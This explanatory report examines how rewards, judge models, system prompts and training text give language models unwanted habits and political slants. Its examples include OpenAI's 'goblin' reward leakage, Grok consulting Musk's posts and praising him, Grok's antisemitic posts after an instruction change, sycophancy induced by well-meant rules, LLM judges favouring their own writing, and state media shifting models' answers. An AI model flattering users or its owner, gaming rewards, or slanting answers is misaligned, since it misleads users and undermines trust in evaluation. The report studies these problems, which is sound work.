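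Critics object mainly to who writes the rules. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that a private company's constitution lacks the legitimacy of a real one because no political community stands behind it, and he wants the public to help draft it. Anthropic had tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them, and roughly half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, but had similar political leanings. Changing who wrote the rules apparently affected the model's politics less than one might expect, though both models had the same pretraining.

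Another objection is that publishing the rules reveals only part of the training. OpenAI writes that the choice of reward signals and "their relative weighting" shape a model's behaviour, but it does not publish that weighting. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that was noticeably more sycophantic than the previous version.

Rules can also have unintended effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model turn values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into instructions for grading answers, then trained a small Llama model on the grades. Instructions that emphasised these values led to 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. The researchers had searched for 20 values likely to have this effect, whereas values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement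 and sometimes reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a kind-sounding rule can encourage flattery, but not that most such rules do.

A written instruction can also reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. Answers selected using these scores were less sycophantic than answers selected without the request. The same model can evidently apply different standards, so the wording of its instructions deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of raters.

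### When models judge text by models

A model that applies written rules also applies its own preferences. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models score summaries of news articles. The models tended to rate their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. When the researchers finetuned a model to recognise its own writing better, it also favoured that writing more.

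*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge model also gives higher scores to models trained on text from the judge itself or from another model in its family. When a developer uses one model to write the training data and a closely related model to grade the result, the grades will therefore probably be too high.

Familiar wording may explain part of this. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that model judges give higher ratings than human judges do to text that is easy for the models to predict, whether or not the models wrote it. This resembles the typicality bias in human raters.

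The distinction matters for Constitutional AI, where both answers in a pair come from the same model. Favouritism towards the author can't give either answer an advantage, but a preference for predictable text can still favour the more conventional one. When a developer selects from several models' answers, both biases can affect the choice, and the data may drift towards the judge's own style. Anthropic's mixture of human and model ratings gives some protection, mainly on the questions that people rate.

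### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

A preference passed unintentionally from one reward into several generations of OpenAI's models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed the increases but didn't find them alarming.

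With GPT-5.4 the habit became much more obvious, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the assistant. Their conversations accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per answer there as elsewhere. The instructions for this personality called for playful language but didn't mention goblins.

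OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the words became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

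According to OpenAI, some rewarded answers contained the words, the model learned to use them more often, and its answers then became finetuning examples that strengthened the habit. When staff searched the finetuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and related habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

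The evidence that the reward played a role is strong, because OpenAI compared answers to identical tasks. It is less clear how much reusing outputs added. OpenAI found the words in the finetuning data but didn't report training a model without those examples, so some of the increase in GPT-5.5 may have another cause.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that talks about goblins, and users could easily see and count the mentions. If a reward happened to favour presenting one side of a dispute first or more warmly, the same process could spread that habit, which would be much harder to find by searching for words. Even when searching for animal words, OpenAI had to check the context, since most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

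## Do deployed systems carry their makers' views, and can the cause be traced?

OpenAI traced its goblins by searching its own training data and comparing scores from its rewards. Outsiders who suspect that Grok repeats Elon Musk's opinions can't do either. They have only Grok's answers, the instructions xAI publishes and the little it discloses about training.

### Did xAI carry out the rewrite?

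The Decoder reported that Musk planned in June 2025 to have Grok 3.5, which he was considering renaming Grok 4, edit text and then to train a later model on the result.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. A few days later, Musk posted on X that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through its instructions, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". (A foundation model is the pretrained model underneath an assistant.) He promised that the next one would be better because xAI was choosing its training data more selectively. So by his own account, the Grok of that summer had not learned from a cleaned corpus. Choosing documents more selectively is also filtering, which is less than he had announced.

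xAI published almost nothing about how it had trained Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that it came without a system card, the report that other leading developers usually publish with a new model. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* listed its training methods and datasets as undisclosed. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, xAI got no credit for disclosing which of its products supplied usage data for training.

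Musk described the rewriting again in September 2025, at a conference held by the All-In podcast. According to Fortune (2025), he said that Grok looks at a page, decides what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites it. Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* reports that he meant this for books, PDFs and websites as well, and presented it as a way to clean Grok's training data. He spoke in the present tense, so some rewriting was probably under way, but he didn't say how much or which model would be trained on it.

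xAI, by then also using the name SpaceXAI, published more detail in 2026 to comply with a European disclosure rule. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated in August to cover Grok 4.6, the company says its main source was publicly available material from the internet. It says it also generated synthetic data with its own models, including Grok 4.3, to fill gaps where specialised data are scarce, such as in reasoning, coding and safety. The summary mentions neither a rewritten corpus nor Grokipedia.

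SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes one such loop. Grok 4.5 models wrote worked examples in science, software engineering and office work, model-based checks removed the faulty ones, and Grok 4.6 trained on the rest. Other developers commonly use synthetic data in this way.

Grok trains on the outputs of earlier Groks, but nobody outside xAI can tell whether any version learned from a rewritten body of human knowledge. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) lists "data generated internally" among the pretraining data, which could cover a few textbook exercises or millions of rewritten pages. xAI seems unlikely to have replaced the whole corpus, because it calls public internet material its primary source.

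### What caused Grok's political episodes?

A developer can change a model's answers within minutes by editing the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. Retraining takes far longer, so when an answer changes overnight, an edit to the system prompt is the likely cause.

| Episode | Immediate cause | Part played by training |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: Grok brings up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | System prompt, which xAI said someone had changed without authorisation | Probably small |
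| July 2025: antisemitic posts | Instructions to the bot, and the user posts it was answering | Supplied the language, but not the occasion |
| July 2025: Grok 4 looks up Musk's posts before answering | Search | Apparently taught the model to look, for unknown reasons |
| May to July 2025: many answers move to the right | Mainly the system prompt | Unknown |
| November 2025: extravagant praise of Musk | Unknown | Unknown |

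The antisemitic posts came from the version of Grok that replies to people on X. AI Central's *How Grok was Freed* shows an edit to xAI's public prompt file that deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. AI Central wasn't sure the file was genuine, but concluded that this one line had freed Grok from censorship.

xAI gave a somewhat different explanation when it apologised on 12 July. An update had left outdated code active for 16 hours, it wrote, with instructions that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok had then echoed extremist users. xAI added that this had nothing to do with the underlying language model.

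xAI fixed the problem too quickly to have retrained Grok, which supports the company's account. But instructions can only bring out what a model is already able to write. Neither set of instructions mentioned Hitler, whom Grok praised, so Grok must have drawn on the posts it was shown and on what it had learned earlier from the web and X.

Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are the most direct case of an owner's views reaching users. People who asked for its view on Israel and the Palestinians could watch it search X for Musk's posts. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this in July 2025 and found no instruction to do so in the system prompt. He guessed that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and searched for Musk's views for that reason. xAI gave nearly the same explanation and changed the instructions to stop the behaviour. The opinion came from search,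 but the tendency to look for it must have come from training. It could be an accident of teaching the model to use search tools, or something that xAI's rewards encouraged.

For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (September 2025), New York Times reporters tested versions of Grok from different dates on 41 political questions written by the research organisation NORC. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The reporters linked the changes to xAI's updates, including short edits to Grok's instructions. In one case, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version named low fertility instead.

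This is good evidence that xAI adjusted Grok to suit its owner, and it shows that retraining had little to do with it. The leftward movement on social issues suggests that instructions are an imprecise way to steer a model, which is presumably why Musk wanted to change the data. xAI hasn't released anything that would let outsiders determine which of the explanations described earlier accounts for Grok's praise of Musk in November.

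### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is the closest thing to Musk's rewritten corpus that outsiders can inspect. xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. Days later, he said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

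Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by Grok, initially took much of its text from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) counted 885,279 entries at launch. Of the articles its researchers collected, 56% carried Wikipedia's licence and were on average 90% similar to the Wikipedia article on the same subject. The others, which were more fully Grok's own work, were 3.2 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", and 13 times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and Infowars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither.

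The researchers also found a lower share of reliable sources in Grokipedia when they used a separate set of reliability scores for websites, which weakens the objection that Musk disputes the judgment of Wikipedia's editors. A better objection is that Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources per article, and a longer list is more likely to contain a bad one. That may explain much of the factor of 3.2, but hardly the factor of 13. The researchers acknowledge that the worst sources were a trivial share of all citations, and Grokipedia relied more than Wikipedia on academic and government sources.

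A later comparison, *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), describes newer versions of Grokipedia as less dependent on Wikipedia's text, so the 56% is probably out of date. Readers can't edit Grokipedia's articles but can suggest corrections. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the people who do so with Wikipedia's editors, measuring how active each page's contributors are elsewhere on the same site. For pages with at least two edits on each site, the two sites' measures were only weakly correlated (0.18, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). The same subject seems to attract different kinds of people on the two sites, though the data come only from shortly after xAI introduced suggested corrections.

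Independent checks of Grokipedia have found many errors. PolitiFact's Tuquero concluded that it was least reliable where it departed from Wikipedia. A year after the launch, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found many mistakes, but he also credited it with finding details in obscure parts of the internet, which Wikipedia could learn from. By then, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026), the site had stopped updating and almost nobody had noticed.

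Other companies' chatbots use Grokipedia. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, had cited it nine times in answer to more than a dozen questions. The subjects included pay in Iran's Basij militia and the life of Richard Evans, a historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving (Muntinga, 2026, *Guardian research*). Some of the details about Evans were false. Anthropic's Claude had cited Grokipedia too, on petroleum production and Scottish ales.

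ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on subjects where Grokipedia's errors are notorious, such as the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 or the HIV epidemic, according to Liberal.gr's *Το ChatGPT αντλεί απαντήσεις από την Grokipedia του Ίλον Μασκ* ("ChatGPT draws answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia"). OpenAI replied that it aims to draw on a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints. xAI replied to the Guardian, "Legacy media lies."

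These citations come from search, so they don't show that anyone trained a model on Grokipedia. The evidence for such training is circumstantial. Musk described the same rewriting of Wikipedia pages as a way to clean Grok's data. *Epistemic Substitution* points out that Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's weighted training mix. Encyclopedias are valuable training text, and xAI owns Grokipedia. Its crawler was also collecting public web pages until June 2026, eight months after Grokipedia appeared. Still, Kirschenbaum's description of Grokipedia as training data goes beyond what xAI has disclosed.

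Researchers could get better evidence by switching off a model's search, giving it the first half of sentences found only in Grokipedia, and measuring how often it reproduces the second half. A research team has done this with Chinese state media.

### How state media slants other companies' models

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examines whether text written under Chinese government direction affects chatbots from American companies that the government doesn't control. The researchers mostly use the term "state-coordinated media" because people use the word "propaganda" as a political weapon. Their collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

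The researchers first searched for text from the state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. Of its 189 million Chinese documents, about 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long passages with the articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the rest, so a developer couldn't remove most of these documents by blocking official sources.

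Commercial developers keep their datasets secret, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorised text from state-coordinated media. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of such media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

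To test how such text affects a model, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, matched to the scripted news by topic and date, and a third on other Chinese web text. All three then got the same English post-training. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared its answers with the original model's.

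After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also shifted the answers in the government's favour, but less, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general, and the scripts add to it. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web text answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

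The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages with similar characters, such as Japanese. This suggested testing commercial models for it by asking the same question in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%.

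With a language model as the judge, Waight and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, and it was stronger in the larger ones:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China's government |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

They got similar results with questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

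Finally, they tested models on 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This result is only a correlation, and the researchers concede that the findings of each of their six studies have other possible explanations. They also can't train a commercial model without state media for comparison. The Llama experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the scripted articles came late in training and made up much of the model's Chinese training data.

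Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic very probably did not want their models to praise the Chinese Communist Party in Chinese. A model can evidently acquire a political slant from human-written text, without synthetic data and without its developer wanting it to. The original scripts are propaganda by Jowett and O'Donnell's definition, since officials wrote them to shape opinion. A chatbot that repeats their content has no such purpose, but its answers obscure where the content came from, which Waight and colleagues compare to laundering.

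China is unlikely to be the only source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. It found that state media supply up to 17.8% of the web data in some less common languages, with the highest share in Uyghur. Its definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so the figure does not measure propaganda.

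Search can produce a similar gap between languages. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) looked at which of a country's news outlets AI systems cite. When users asked in the national language instead of English, the share of citations going to state-controlled outlets rose from 6.0% to 16.7%. Auditors of a chatbot that searches the web therefore can't tell whether a slant comes from its training data or from the pages it has just read.

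### What tests of political slant measure

Developers have begun to publish their own tests of political bias. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes OpenAI's, which has roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, inflaming it, voicing political opinions of its own, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. OpenAI tested only its own models. It reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions drew out more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but that figure would be low in any case because most conversations have nothing to do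 with politics.

Anthropic compared several companies' models in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), using 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model had helped equally well with both.

| Model | Pairs handled even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
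| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic graded its own and its rivals' models with one of its own models, which could have biased the results because models tend to favour their own writing. But Anthropic's models didn't come first, and when it repeated the grading with GPT-5, the two graders agreed on 92% of the answers.

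For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected more than 180,000 judgments from about 10,000 Americans on 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. The participants saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and Democrats and Republicans agreed on this for many questions. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least. They rated xAI's the second most slanted, although Musk had promised an alternative to left-leaning AI.

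Grok models looked left-leaning to the public in early 2025, moved right on many of the New York Times's questions that summer and came second for even-handedness in Anthropic's test that autumn. These results are compatible because they concern different versions and settings of Grok and measure different things. A model that writes equally good essays for both parties can still take a side when a user asks which party is right. It can also treat a true claim and a false one even-handedly, and Anthropic's method would count that in its favour.

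*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) compared how positively models from different parts of the world rate political figures. Ratings differed by the language of the question and by the developer's region, and the researchers found these two influences hard to separate. The paper's example is YandexGPT, a Russian model that supports only Russian and English. It may reflect the ideology of Russian texts simply because they make up more of its training data. Its makers' moderation policies, shaped by local law and norms, could have the same effect.

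For Chinese models, the law is a known cause. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A Chinese model's silence on a subject may therefore reflect a government order, even if its training data covered the subject thoroughly. A model's region combines its makers' wishes with the state's demands and the text available in the language, although the title of the previous study suggests that ideology comes from creators.

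Researchers can narrow down the cause by asking the same questions with and without the system prompt, and with search on and off, changing one thing at a time. If a slant disappears without the system prompt, the instructions caused it. If it remains when both the system prompt and search are off, training caused it, but researchers can't tell from the answers whether it came from the pretraining text, the raters or the synthetic examples. To separate these sources, they need versions of the model from before and after each training stage, as Yang and colleagues had when they studied sycophancy. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely release such versions.

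xAI has also tested Grok for slant. The behaviour tests in its Grok 4.5 card include one called "Epistemic Bias". The Grok 4.6 card, published a month later, still covers sycophancy but has no section under that name.

### What companies must disclose about synthetic data

Two laws now require developers to publish something about their training data. One of them, the EU's AI Act, requires a summary in a standard format for every general-purpose model sold in the EU. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. They must state whether they trained on synthetic data that they or others generated for them, what kind of data it was and which models produced it. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared the summaries available in July 2026. Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Hugging Face and the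 Polish developer SpeakLeash answered yes for the models he tabulated. Only Switzerland's Apertus and the image company Bria answered no.

That "yes" conveys little, because Hugging Face would give the same answer for its mathematics exercises as another company would for a politically rewritten encyclopedia. The form has no field for the share of the data that is synthetic or the instructions the generating model received, and nobody audits the answers. Even the total amount of data is vague, because the top category is "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text. Six of the 11 models in Maynard's comparison fall into it, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with three billion parameters.

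Developers can still choose to add detail. In July 2026, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) stated only that its own models, "including Grok", had generated synthetic data for targeted objectives. The August update named Grok 4.3, described the objectives and added that xAI's tutors, whom it employs to create training data, had used its models to produce synthetic conversations.

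California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics, including whether they used synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. OpenAI met the requirement with one description for all its systems that lists synthetic data as one of several broad sources.

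xAI sued to overturn the law three days before it took effect, according to Goodwin (2026), a law firm. It argues that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors. California replies that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from. LawAI, which studies AI law, sees weighty principles on both sides, since companies have a legitimate interest in their secret methods and the public has many unanswered questions.

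A federal judge refused to suspend California's training-transparency law while xAI's challenge continues, because the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (order quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The appeal judges also seemed sceptical at a hearing on 18 November 2026, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026), but they had not ruled by 28 November. If California wins, xAI will keep telling the public that it uses synthetic data, which it has already admitted in Europe.

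### What would settle the question?

To test the charge of propaganda against a company that rewrites its training data, investigators would need the documents from before and after the rewriting. They could draw a random sample of the changes and have people with different politics check both versions of each against independent records, without knowing which was the original. If the edits mostly followed the owner's known views instead of the records, that would support the charge.

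Next, the investigators would have to show that the changes affect the model. They would train two models in the same way, one on the original documents and one on the rewritten ones, and question both without a system prompt or search. They should train a third model on documents that the same Grok model had rewritten only for clarity, since any rewriting by Grok may introduce some of its habits. They would need to train each model several times because chance alone can make a trait appear or vanish, as Roe and colleagues found. To see whether the slant grows, they would have each model rewrite the data for its successor over several generations, with the instructions unchanged.

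To establish what the owner intended, they would also need the company's internal instructions and messages.

Only xAI could provide most of this, but outsiders could run a smaller version now. Wikipedia and Grokipedia are public, and many of their articles cover the same subjects. Researchers could continue pretraining one copy of an open model on the articles Grok rewrote and another on Wikipedia's versions, then compare the two copies' answers to political questions. Waight and colleagues did much the same with scripted and unscripted news. The comparison would show how Grok's edits affect a model trained on them, but not whether xAI has ever trained Grok that way.
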